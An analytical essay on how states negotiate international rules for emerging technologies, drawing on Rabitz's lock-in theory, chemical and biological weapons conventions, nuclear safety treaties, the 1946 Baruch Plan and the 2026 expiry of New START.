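The benefit of combining treaties into one package can grow with the number of issues. Suppose five governments consider ten treaties, and the value of each treaty to each government follows a normal distribution with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If the values are independent, each government has about a 69% chance of gaining from any given treaty, but the chance that all five gain from it is only about 16%. If the ten treaties form one package, gains and losses partly cancel out. Each government then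 has about a 94% chance of gaining from the package, and the chance that all five gain is about 75%.

This works only if the treaties are worth having on average and no single loss is overwhelming. A government that considers a weapon essential to its survival will not give it up in exchange for nine small concessions. Negotiating issues as a package can also delay agreement on the easier ones, as it did in the Doha trade round.

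The concessions used to persuade countries to join an agreement may be dangerous. The nuclear non-proliferation system offers countries peaceful nuclear technology in return for giving up weapons. Critics say this bargain has led some states to develop weapons they would not otherwise have built, as Trager (2022) notes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*.

### Using the same institution again

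Governments can use existing institutions to deal with new inventions. *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance* explains that most major multilateral institutions now have a conference of the parties, a standing assembly of member states that can adopt new commitments. Some of these assemblies require consensus, while others can decide by a majority. If founding an institution takes five years and adding each subject takes one, covering ten subjects would take 60 years of work with separate institutions and 15 with a shared one.

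When governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the convention already had members, meetings and a procedure for adding protocols on new weapons. Yet after eight years of discussion, in December 2021 they barely managed to agree on ten more days of talks for the following year. Trager argues that chemical and biological weapons were easier to restrict because some powerful countries considered them less effective than the alternatives, whereas autonomous weapons look likely to become more useful.

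Using an existing institution saves the work of setting up a new one, but it cannot make its members willing to accept limits. If several technologies are negotiated in the same institution, a dispute among its members may also stop talks on all of them at once.

### One ban for later inventions

A treaty can avoid repeated negotiations if its original text covers technologies nobody has invented yet. If it bans a list of substances, inspectors know exactly what to look for, but a chemist may evade the ban by altering a molecule. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention instead use a *general-purpose criterion*, which bans hostile purposes, whatever the substance.

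The biological convention covers germs, other biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may therefore keep a few vials of anthrax to test a vaccine, but not tonnes. Under the chemical convention, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and amount suit that purpose, so a waterworks may keep chlorine that would be illegal in a bomb.

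As a definition, the criterion has kept up well with new science. Scientists developed genetic engineering after states concluded the biological convention in 1972, but the ban covered engineered weapons without an amendment. Rhodes and Kemp report that members of both conventions have repeatedly affirmed that the treaties apply to all advances in the relevant sciences.

Inspection has been slower to adapt. The chemical convention's lists of chemicals determine much of what members must declare and inspectors routinely check. The Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists had developed, were missing from those lists when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018. The general ban already covered them, but members added them to the lists only in 2019, and the change took effect in 2020.

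The biological convention, which has no inspectors, is even harder to enforce, and the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale. Trager still thinks the ban is useful, because scientists cannot openly admit to working on such weapons.

Exceptions to a ban create further disputes. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows some toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and governments have disagreed about whether this includes drugs that incapacitate people. Russian forces pumped such a drug into a Moscow theatre during a hostage crisis in 2002, and well over a hundred hostages died. The convention's members decided only in 2021, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that the law enforcement exception does not cover using such drugs as aerosols.

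The criterion also permits dangerous work by people with good intentions. In 2012 Dutch researchers showed that relatively common laboratory techniques could make the deadly H5N1 flu virus far more contagious, though also less deadly. They were not making a weapon, so the Biological Weapons Convention did not forbid the work, even though an accidental release could have killed many people.

A ban on hostile purposes therefore works best for technologies whose main danger is deliberate misuse. It would not prevent an experiment with a hidden danger or a profitable practice that slowly damages the climate, because the people involved may not intend any harm. To prevent these harms, governments would have to limit how, or how much, people use the technologies involved, and they usually have to negotiate those limits separately for each technology.

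## What changes as a technology matures

Governments need some idea of the harm a technology does before they can limit how people use it, and at first they often have none. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow", as David Collingridge wrote of his dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), find that later writers often cite the dilemma without engaging much with the rest of Collingridge's work, where he explains why control slows down. Part of his explanation is entrenchment, which resembles the lock-in of technologies in Arthur's model. Another part is scale, because he thought mistakes were hardest to correct in technologies with long construction times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. For example, if a country starts one reactor a year and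 each takes eight years to build, it has about eight unfinished reactors whenever engineers discover a design fault.

He also described a "hedging circle", in which planners who fear power cuts build large power stations to meet a high forecast of demand. Electricity is then plentiful, consumers get into the habit of using more, and the forecast comes true. The planners conclude that they were right to build, and that smaller or more flexible systems would have been a gamble.

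The dilemma is milder for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, reviews forty years of regulation and finds many successes, mostly with new technologies that caused harm in familiar ways. A car with a new kind of engine still emits known pollutants, so regulators can predict much of the damage. They still usually act late, but supporters of regulation start to win as traffic grows and engineers show that cleaner cars are affordable. This is good evidence against the view that late control always fails. But the successes come mainly from the United States and other industrial democracies, where one government can impose a rule on every manufacturer, whereas no authority can impose one on sovereign states.

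### Rabitz's theory of early and late agreements

Rabitz adapts the dilemma to agreements between states. In Collingridge's version, early control fails because people know too little. Rabitz adds that it also fails because governments want different things.

1. At first, governments are uncertain about what harm a technology does, whether engineers can make it work and whether it will pay. They estimate its costs and benefits differently, so they disagree about what rules would be worth having.
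2. Only a few states have the technology, and they prefer looser rules than the rest.
3. Early agreements are therefore shallow, usually declarations, recommendations or technical guidelines.
4. Over the decades, research reduces the uncertainty and the technology spreads. Both obstacles shrink, and deeper agreements become feasible.
5. Meanwhile, industries, ministries and habits grow up around the technology and around the early guidelines. When governments are at last ready for binding rules, they start from the ones they have, and make them binding without changing much of what they require.

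In an earlier book, Rabitz measures the depth of a set of rules by how precise they are, how far they bind states, and how much support they have from mechanisms such as compliance procedures. Each of these can change without the others. For example, a vague guideline that becomes a vague treaty is more binding, but it may not restrain anyone who was not already showing restraint.

The fourth step implies that agreement can get easier as more states acquire a technology. Suppose a technology is worth 30 in total to the states that use it, divided in proportion to how much of it each has, and exposes each of ten states to an expected harm of 5. The total harm is 50, so the ten together would be better off without it. If one state has all of the technology, it gets 30 − 5 = 25 and opposes a ban, while the other nine lose 5 each and want one. If each state has a tenth, the total harm is still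 50, but each gets 3 − 5 = −2, so all ten prefer a ban.

How the capability is distributed matters more here than how many states have it. If one state has 55% of the technology and the other nine have 5% each, there are still ten capable states, but the largest state gets 16.5 − 5 = 11.5 and opposes the ban. With these figures, any state with more than a sixth of the total will oppose it. Civil nuclear power is closer to this uneven case than the number of countries with reactors suggests. Rabitz reports that China, France and the United States have half of the world's reactors.

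States that agree on what the rules should be can still gain by breaking them. In the equal case, a state that secretly keeps its tenth while the others give up theirs gets a benefit of 3 and faces a risk of only 0.5, so it gains 2.5 by cheating. The spread of a technology can bring governments' preferences closer together without solving this free-rider problem, and it increases the number of states that must be monitored.

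Preferences may also converge on loose rules. If half of the harm falls on future generations and governments ignore it, each of the ten equal states weighs a risk of 2.5 against a benefit of 3, and all of them want to keep the technology. Rabitz's evidence allows for this. He observes that nuclear-armed states tend to oppose disarmament, that states with strong cyberwarfare capabilities are less inclined to accept controls on those capabilities, and that governments with strong crop biotechnology industries want rules that don't obstruct exports. This evidence shows that states with the capability tend to prefer loose rules, but not that they change their minds when others acquire it too. The newcomers may adopt the views of the states they have joined.

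Unequal capability can even help. Rabitz acknowledges a long tradition of scholarship on how a few powerful states use their leverage to set up rules that benefit everyone. He also notes that issue linkage, in which states trade concessions across different issues, can help. When one state has all of the technology in the example, the other nine have only one government to persuade. A ban is worth 45 to them, so they could offer that state concessions worth 30 and still gain 15.

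Less uncertainty does not always make agreement easier, either. The political scientist Oran Young argued in 1989 that governments may find it easier to accept a fair rule when they cannot tell whom it will favour. Suppose a rule will give one of two states a benefit of 6 and the other a loss of 2, and each state is equally likely to benefit. Each expects to gain 2 on average, so both sign. If research shows beforehand which state will lose, that state refuses. Governments can therefore be divided by learning who will profit from a technology, even though learning how dangerous it is can unite them. Rabitz's fourth step thus fits technologies better when the main uncertainty is about a shared danger than when it is about which country will lead.

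### When the best chance might come

Two invented curves show how the two trends could combine. Let *t* be the number of decades since the technology appeared. Suppose governments could accept an agreement of depth 0.1 + 0.1*t*, where 1 would be a fully adequate arrangement, and could still change a share 1 − 0.1*t* of the technology and its rules. If the lower value limits what a new agreement can achieve, the results are as follows:

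| Decades | Acceptable depth | Changeable share | Possible result |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 4.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The best result is 0.55, after four and a half decades. Governments could reach 1 by waiting nine decades if there were no entrenchment, or at once if there were no early disagreements.

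Rabitz gives no such figures, and the date of the peak depends entirely on the slopes. If entrenchment happens twice as fast, the peak comes after three decades and is only 0.4. If governments come to accept deeper rules twice as fast, the peak also comes after three decades but reaches 0.7. An early peak can therefore be good or bad. Governments would also have trouble recognising the peak when it came, because they would have to know how both curves would continue.

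### Synthetic biology, an early case

Rabitz's example of the early stage is synthetic biology, the design or re-engineering of living things. The field includes building genomes from chemicals, assembling cells from standard parts, and altering whole wild species by releasing organisms that spread an engineered gene.

As of January 2025, international rules on synthetic biology were limited. The World Health Organization had issued non-binding guidelines on genetically modified mosquitoes. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention had discussed hostile uses of synthetic biology at their review conferences but had not agreed on specific rules. Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity and its biosafety protocol had adopted several non-binding decisions, which mostly repeated existing commitments and general advice to be cautious. There were no international standards for assessing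 the risks of synthetic biology, and almost no dedicated arrangements for sharing the technology with poorer countries.

Both of the early obstacles in the theory were clearly present in synthetic biology. Governments disagreed about what the field was and how it differed from older genetic engineering, and nobody could say much about its commercial value. Institutions in China and a few industrialised countries did most of the research. Countries with little capability asked for access to the technology, a share of the benefits, or protection from the risks. The United States resisted rules that might weaken its companies' intellectual property or subject their products to burdensome risk assessments.

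Rabitz finds no sign that synthetic biology is locked in yet. The research is scattered, and no united industry lobbies for the field. If he is right, governments are still free to choose good rules for synthetic biology but cannot agree on any.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* suggests a different reason for the weak rules. It lists synthetic biology among the technologies that are hard to control because one name covers many activities. A modified mosquito and a bacterium that makes a drug in a closed tank pose different risks, so negotiations about "synthetic biology" can get stuck on definitions. If Rabitz is right that immaturity is the problem, rules for the whole field should deepen as it matures. If the problem is the broad name, progress should come earlier on narrow subjects, such as organisms that spread an engineered gene in the wild, while talks about the whole field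 remain shallow for decades.

### Nuclear power safety, a late case

Rabitz's example of the late stage is nuclear power, which began in the 1950s in the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union. Its earliest binding rules, such as the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, mostly dealt with who was liable for nuclear damage. Rules on preventing accidents were advisory, including the safety standards that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) issued in 1978.

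The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) recounts that work in the mid-1960s on an emergency assistance treaty produced no agreement because the IAEA's members judged it unattainable. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, they thought a binding treaty would be useful but slow to negotiate, so they settled for two sets of guidelines, published in 1984 and 1985.

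After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, governments negotiated the binding conventions on notification and assistance in only four months and adopted them that September. A treaty that had been unattainable in the 1960s was therefore still possible in 1986. But Rabitz points out that these conventions only gave legal force to existing guidelines and practices.

A convention on preventing accidents took eight more years. People had been suggesting a binding safety convention since the 1960s, and an IAEA conference took up the idea in 1991. Some governments wanted the convention to cover the whole nuclear industry, including fuel and waste, but after long discussions it was limited to civil power plants on land. The 1994 *Convention on Nuclear Safety* reaffirms that the state where a reactor stands is responsible for its safety. It took effect after 22 states had ratified it.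 At least 17 of them had to have a working reactor, so states without reactors could not bring it into force alone.

The convention requires its members to regulate their reactors and provide for things like trained staff, safety assessments and emergency plans. Members report on their own performance every three years and question one another about it, but the convention has no penalties. Rabitz argues that the convention mostly turned existing technical advice into law. He cites other scholars who find its rules on closing unsafe reactors vague and its procedures for review and compliance weak. One of the scholars he cites attributes these faults to the nuclear industry's preferences.

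The 1997 convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste covered much of what governments had left out in 1994, so an omission from an early treaty need not be permanent. But its drafters copied the structure of the 1994 convention, including the system of mutual review, as one would expect if early rules become locked in.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume gives a more favourable account of how the 1994 convention worked. About three times as many delegates attended the second review meeting in 2002 as the first in 1999. Many governments began to publish their reports, along with the questions they received and their answers. By 2005 every country with an operating nuclear power plant had joined. Members can thus make a treaty more demanding in practice without changing its text, and a theory based on comparing texts may not account for this. But the chapter's three authors worked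 in the IAEA's legal office, and attendance is a poor measure of safety. The 2005 meeting concluded that all the members present were complying with the convention, but six years later three reactors melted down at Fukushima in Japan, a member country.

### The attempt to amend the convention after Fukushima

Fukushima led to a reform attempt that serves as a late test of the theory, though Rabitz does not use it as one. In December 2013 Switzerland proposed an amendment requiring members to design and build reactors to prevent accidents and avoid long-term contamination of the surrounding land. Under the proposal, these objectives "shall also be applied to existing plants".

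According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), members voted by a two-thirds majority to hold a conference on the proposal, and a working group met eight times to prepare for it. When the conference opened in Vienna on 9 February 2015, members concluded that they could not reach consensus on the amendment and adopted a non-binding declaration the same day. The declaration sets nearly the same objectives as the amendment for new reactors, but for existing ones it asks only for regular safety assessments and for improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable".

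This is much what one would expect if the technology was locked in. Governments accepted demanding principles for reactors not yet built but left themselves more room with existing ones. The cost of improving old plants is a plausible reason. The Japan Times (2015) reported before the conference that the cost of meeting stricter standards was part of the dispute.

The opponents also argued that an amendment would get stuck in lengthy parliamentary ratification, according to The Japan Times' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (2015). This is lock-in of the rules, since a convention with 77 members is hard to amend whatever the amendment contains. elEconomista's *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step* quoted a European diplomat who said the opponents saw the proposal as "a matter of national sovereignty". That objection has little to do with the technology's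 maturity, because governments could have raised it in 1960.

The episode is also evidence against the idea that preferences converge. Reuters' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* names Russia and the United States, two of the countries that had used nuclear power the longest, as opponents. Switzerland, which proposed the stricter rules, also had reactors. After six decades, states with nuclear power still disagreed about how far to regulate it.

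In ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, the head of Switzerland's nuclear regulator called the result a success for nuclear safety worldwide. The declaration did put its principles on the agenda of future review meetings, so governments would have to explain what they were doing about them. But the regulator's own proposal had just failed, so it had an obvious reason to praise the substitute.

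### What the two cases can establish

Rabitz presents the cases as illustrations. They show that his theory can make sense of two quite different histories, but not how often it holds. Synthetic biology and nuclear power differ in much more than age. A reactor is huge, expensive and fixed in one place, while a laboratory can be small and cheap, and an engineered organism can cross borders by itself. Nuclear power is therefore a poor guide to how synthetic biology will look in fifty years. A counterexample to the theory would be a mature technology for which states made radically new rules, and two cases chosen as typical are unlikely to include one.

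The theory is also hard to test from results alone, because it predicts weak rules both early and late in a technology's development, for different reasons. A test has to examine why the rules are weak. If nuclear safety law is weak because the technology is locked in, countries building their first reactor should accept stricter rules than countries with fifty old ones. If it is weak because countries want to protect their sovereignty, the two groups should resist about equally.

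Rabitz's claim that governments would have made better rules without lock-in is the weakest part of the nuclear case. He cites scholars who think stronger monitoring or a central international regulator would make nuclear power safer. They may be right, but this shows only that better rules were desirable, not that governments would have agreed to them. Reformers did propose stronger rules at the time. The law journal note *Chernobyl: Its Implications for International Atomic Energy Regulation*, for instance, recommended extending the duty to notify from accidents to all nuclear incidents. Showing that lock-in was decisive would require evidence that governments were ready to accept such a proposal but dropped it because of their existing investments or rules.

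Governments may also have left the international rules weak because they thought national regulation was working. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts nuclear power as a success. It puts Chernobyl's toll at roughly 35 early deaths and about 4,000 projected cancer deaths, and compares this with an estimated 13,200 deaths from coal-fired power in the United States in 2010 alone. It credits the record to multiple layers of protection, a small number of competently run plants, and wide agreement that the danger called for strict control. The comparison is a good reason not to treat weak treaties as proof of weak safety. But we can learn little about rare disasters from a few decades, as the article accepts. If an accident much worse than Chernobyl had a 1% chance each year, there would still be a 67% chance of getting through forty years without one.

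The theory is most convincing as an account of how treaty texts develop. In nuclear safety, governments repeatedly turned advice into law and seldom added much to it. Some evidence suggests that lock-in caused this, and the 2015 conference strengthens the case somewhat. Much less evidence supports the claim that the spread of a technology brings governments closer to agreement, which the same conference weakens.

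### Inspection, science and accidents

Other changes, such as better inspection, can make agreement easier over time, even if capability stays as unequal as it was. Seismologists, for example, became much better at telling underground nuclear tests from earthquakes, which made a ban on such tests easier to check.

To keep catching violators at the same rate, inspectors have to improve as fast as the number of sites grows. Suppose they can visit 100 sites a year, there are 200 sites, and a visit to a violator detects the violation half the time. A violator then has a 25% chance of getting caught each year. Instruments that detect violations 90% of the time raise this to 45%. If the technology then spreads to 2,000 sites and the number of visits stays the same, the chance falls to 4.5%. Technologies can also become easier to hide as they improve. Modern centrifuge plants for enriching uranium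 are much smaller than the older gaseous diffusion plants and use far less electricity.

Experts in rival countries can also help one another make a technology safer, but they don't do so just because it has matured. In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) studied when the United States shared methods for preventing accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosions. It shared basic methods with the Soviet Union from 1961 to 1963 and complex ones with Russia from 1994 to 2007, but withheld complex ones from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan between 1998 and 2003. Ding argues that complex methods depend on know-how that scientists can pass on safely only if they have worked together enough to trust each other. Safety methods may get more complex as a technology develops, so cooperation could become harder unless scientists build that trust in the meantime.

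Scientific agreement usually grows with time, and it matters most where researchers have discovered a new way of causing harm. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the most contentious environmental disputes of the past half-century have commonly involved such discoveries, from the smog that car exhaust forms in sunlight to the effects of industrial chemicals on hormones. At first, honest scientific doubt mixes with objections from the industries concerned. These objections become harder to sustain as the science settles, and most of the risks have gradually come under some control. The main exception is climate change. Scientists have understood its basic mechanism for more than a century, and most of the later controversy came from people with material or ideological reasons to oppose controls. Scientific consensus removes one excuse for inaction but doesn't reduce the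 costs of acting.

Accidents create demand for rules, but the three best-known reactor accidents had very different results. Three Mile Island exposed the public to very little radiation and led to guidelines. Chernobyl spread radioactive material over much of Europe and led to binding conventions within months. Fukushima led to a declaration. The response to Fukushima may have been weaker because the rules and the industry had become more entrenched by 2011. A simpler explanation is that an accident is most likely to produce a treaty when it harms people in other countries.

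Governments responded quickly to Chernobyl in large part because of earlier work. The guidelines of 1984 and 1985 already set out how to report accidents and arrange help, and governments had developed them partly as a possible basis for a treaty. Earlier work also helped with the Paris and Vienna liability conventions, whose relationship had been unsettled since 1963. Experts laid the groundwork for linking them from 1972 to 1975, but the talks then lapsed. Work resumed in earnest in 1986, and states adopted a joint protocol in 1988. In both cases, the accident gave governments a reason to finish what officials had largely worked out before it.

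## Nuclear weapons from 1945 to 2026

The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 gave governments a much stronger reason to agree than any reactor accident. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had already warned Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt about a postwar arms race in 1944, and in December 1945 Stalin accepted a United Nations commission to study the control of atomic energy. Only the United States had the bomb, so if agreement is easy when few actors are capable, it should have been easy in 1946.

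### The plans of 1946

That January, US Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a government-owned power producer. The committee produced the Acheson-Lilienthal Report in March with help from consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

The report argued that inspection had a weakness, because a plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, and inspectors would have to judge what its owner intended. The committee therefore proposed an international authority that would own or manage the world's uranium mines and every plant able to make bomb material. Governments could keep safer activities, such as research with small reactors. Finding a national enrichment plant would then be enough to prove a violation. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries,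 so a government that seized the ones on its territory would alert the others without gaining a monopoly.

Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen to present the American position, changed the plan before taking it to the commission on 14 June. He added punishment for violators and insisted that no state could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system of control was working.

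Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the commission would discuss methods of control later. The Soviet Union also wanted to keep the veto. On 30 December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

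### Why one state's monopoly did not make agreement easy

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. The two powers expected different things from the postwar world, had conflicting interests in many regions, and had grown more distrustful of each other since early 1945. By the time the talks opened in mid-1946, the American government had already given up whatever hope it had of success.

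The order of the steps would have been a problem even for governments that wanted a deal. Suppose each side gains 4 if neither ends up with bombs, but loses 10 if it gives up its advantage and the other then backs out. A government should go first only if it puts the chance that the other will follow above 10 in 14, or about 71%. If both put the chance at 50%, each insists that the other go first, and a deal that would benefit both fails. This can happen with only two parties, so removing the ten smaller members of the commission would not have helped.

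The episode is therefore good evidence that having few capable actors is not enough to produce agreement. It also does not fit well with Rabitz's claim that states with a technology want looser rules than states without it. The United States had the bomb but proposed the more intrusive system, while the Soviet Union, which did not yet have it, resisted inspection. Rabitz's theory better explains the disagreement over timing, since the Americans wanted to keep their weapons until the last stage and the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed at once.

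But the case is still consistent with the weaker claim that having fewer actors helps, other things being equal. Relations between the two powers were bad and getting worse, and a third or fourth nuclear state could have made talks even harder. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that the period is only a single observation, and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

The failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan is also not a convincing example of lock-out, because the plan probably never could have succeeded. If several causes were each enough to defeat it, removing one of them would not have produced a treaty. Zaidi and Dafoe allow, however, that a large shock to how governments made decisions could have changed the outcome.

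More encouragingly, they find that proposals which would normally look naive can become official policy when a technology seems dangerous enough. Even people who thought mainly in terms of national power supported international control for a time, though some did so cynically. Governments improvised with poor information, and secrecy made this worse. Starting early brought attention and bold ideas in 1946, but governments had little of the knowledge or trust that the plans required.

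### What states agreed as more of them got the bomb

Later governments achieved more, at a time when more states had nuclear weapons. The table counts Israel, which has never declared its weapons, as nuclear-armed from the late 1960s, and India and Pakistan from the late 1980s.

| Year | Arrangement | Nuclear-armed states | How many accepted it at first | Later history |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1946 | Baruch Plan | 1 | 1 | Failed |
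| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | 4 | 3 | Still in force |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 6 | 3 | France and China joined in 1992 |
| 1972 | SALT I | 6 | 2 | Later US-Soviet agreements followed |
| 1991 | START I | 8 | 2 | Expired in 2009 |
| 1996 | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 8 | 6 signed | Not in force |
| 2010 | New START | 9 | 2 | Expired in 2026 |
| 2017 | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 9 | 0 | In force among other states |

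The number of nuclear-armed states does not predict success in this record. The plan with the fewest such states failed completely, and several substantial agreements came later, when more states had nuclear weapons. Those agreements either required less of the nuclear powers than that plan did or left most of them out. SALT I, START I and New START limited only American and Soviet, later Russian, forces. The two largest powers could leave out Britain, France and China because each had at most a few hundred weapons, while they themselves had thousands.

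The partial test ban is a better candidate for lock-out than the Baruch Plan. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had discussed a ban on all nuclear tests since 1958, and the main dispute was over how to distinguish small underground explosions from earthquakes. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered two or three. Because they couldn't agree on a number, the treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, but not underground. The superpowers conducted more tests after the treaty than before it.

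A gap of four or five inspections looks small, although nobody knows whether the US Senate would have ratified a full ban or what Soviet officials would have let inspectors see. France and China would almost certainly have stayed outside. Even so, a full ban in 1963 needed the consent of three governments, while the 1996 treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. Those states took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors.

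Most of the refusals come from states with nuclear weapons, whereas the unanimity arithmetic treats each of those 44 states as equally likely to refuse. At the end of 2023, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states on the list had not ratified the treaty or, in Russia's case, had withdrawn its ratification. Of the 35 other states, only Egypt and Iran had not ratified. The length of the list gave those two a veto, but the treaty would still be unable to enter into force if the list contained only the nuclear-armed states, because its main obstacle is unwillingness among the states it would restrain most.

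The 1996 treaty has probably still had some effect. North Korea was the only state known to have conducted nuclear test explosions from 1999 to 2024. A rule can influence governments that have not made it binding, although many of them may also have stopped testing because they had the data they needed.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best evidence for agreeing early. It let five states keep their nuclear weapons for the time being and asked all others not to acquire any, in return for access to civil nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. For most members this meant forgoing a weapon they had never had, which is much easier than giving up one that armies and industries already depend on. The treaty has been far less successful at disarming the five. Its members failed to agree on a final document at the 2015 and 2022 review conferences. The next conference was due to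 open in April 2026, less than three months after the last limits on the two largest arsenals expired.

The missed chance to eliminate nuclear weapons appeared to return once, forty years after the Baruch Plan. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". According to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*, they discussed eliminating nuclear weapons at Reykjavik the following year, before the talks broke down over American plans for missile defence. They still agreed in 1987 to abolish a whole category of missiles. The Reykjavik talks are evidence against the view that an early failure is final, although they too ended without an agreement to eliminate nuclear weapons.

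### The end of New START and the dispute over China

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, and let each side inspect the other's forces. It expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months. *Садитесь, тройка!*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, is bleaker and describes the two countries as having, for the first time since the 1970s, no arms control treaty, tacit understanding or negotiations. Some Cold War agreements on avoiding accidents and misunderstandings survived, but they do not limit arsenals.

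Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the old ceilings for a time. Kommersant explains that the United States was not interested because it did not want to limit its arsenal while China expanded its own. Washington would consider a new agreement only if China joined.

Two rivals can both accept equal numbers of weapons, but adding a third power can make their demands incompatible. Let *u*, *r* and *c* be the numbers of American, Russian and Chinese weapons. Suppose the United States insists on matching Russia and China together, so that *u* must be at least *r* + *c*, while Russia insists on matching the United States, so that *r* must be at least *u*. Both conditions can hold only if *c* is zero. If China has any weapons, at least one government has to lower its demand, perhaps by deciding that it needs only enough weapons to retaliate, regardless of how many its rivals have.

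Russia makes the problem harder by asking for more countries to be included. According to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, Russia's spokesman Dmitry Peskov said in October that talks could not ignore the British and French arsenals. Meanwhile, France announced that it would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing how large it is.

China has its own reasons to refuse. *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, an analysis from the Polish defence site Portal Obronny, puts China's stockpile at about 600 warheads, the American one at 3,700 and the Russian one at 4,400. A freeze would preserve those ratios. Equality at China's level would require the United States to cut its stockpile by about 84% and Russia by about 86%, and neither is considering cuts close to that size.

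China also relies on secrecy. Its policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, so enough of its relatively small force must survive an attack to strike back. Data on the weapons' locations would help an attacker. Portal Obronny concludes that China's resistance follows from its strategy and that a more attractive offer would not remove it. This argument is convincing for detailed inspections while China's arsenal is its present size, but less convincing for the future. Eurasia Review's *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START* estimates that the arsenal has grown by about 100 warheads a year since 2023. A larger force is easier to protect, so secrecy may come to matter less to China. The Soviet Union, for example, accepted close inspection only when it had thousands of weapons.

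On 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, repeated what Reagan and Gorbachev had declared about nuclear war in 1985, and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. CNA's *What historic Xi-Trump-Putin trilateral summit signals for global diplomacy* notes that they set no timetable and created no mechanism. The five permanent members of the Security Council had made the same statement in January 2022. Their own dialogue had produced no measurable results on arms control since 2010, according to an Arms Control Association analysis that Portal Obronny cites.

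China's willingness to discuss nuclear risks jointly with the United States and Russia was new. China had suspended arms control consultations with the United States in 2024 to protest arms sales to Taiwan, according to Lebanon24's *تعهّد نووي يجمع ترامب وشي وبوتين*, and had long maintained that the two larger nuclear powers should cut their arsenals first.

The most feasible next steps do not limit how many weapons each country may have. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China warn one another before launching certain missiles. Russia already has such agreements with the other two, so only one between the United States and China is missing. A more ambitious step would be for all three to observe the old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China would be unlikely to reach even if it loaded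 every launcher it has. This would let China expand its arsenal while still capping the other two, although nobody could verify compliance without inspections.

New START is the strongest nuclear evidence that an additional capable actor can put an arrangement out of reach. The United States and Russia had jointly limited their nuclear forces for decades, and the growth of China's arsenal gave the United States a reason to stop. But relations between the two countries had also collapsed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, and blamed American hostility. If the two governments had trusted each other, they might have kept the limits for a few years while they approached China, so it is too early to say that the two-party arrangement is permanently lost.

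### Rendall's explanation of why the weapons stayed

In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, the political scientist Matthew Rendall offers an explanation for why nuclear weapons persist that doesn't depend on the number of states. He builds on Nathan Sears's work on why great powers fail to treat dangers to humanity as emergencies. *Securitisation* means presenting an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies extraordinary measures. *Macrosecuritisation* means presenting an issue as such a threat to everyone, and it fails when the most powerful states don't accept the claim or act on it.

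His argument fits Collingridge's dilemma of control. When the bomb was new, there was no consensus on the threat. Leading scientists and many politicians called for international control or even world government, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time more people recognised the danger, governments had organised their defence around the weapons.

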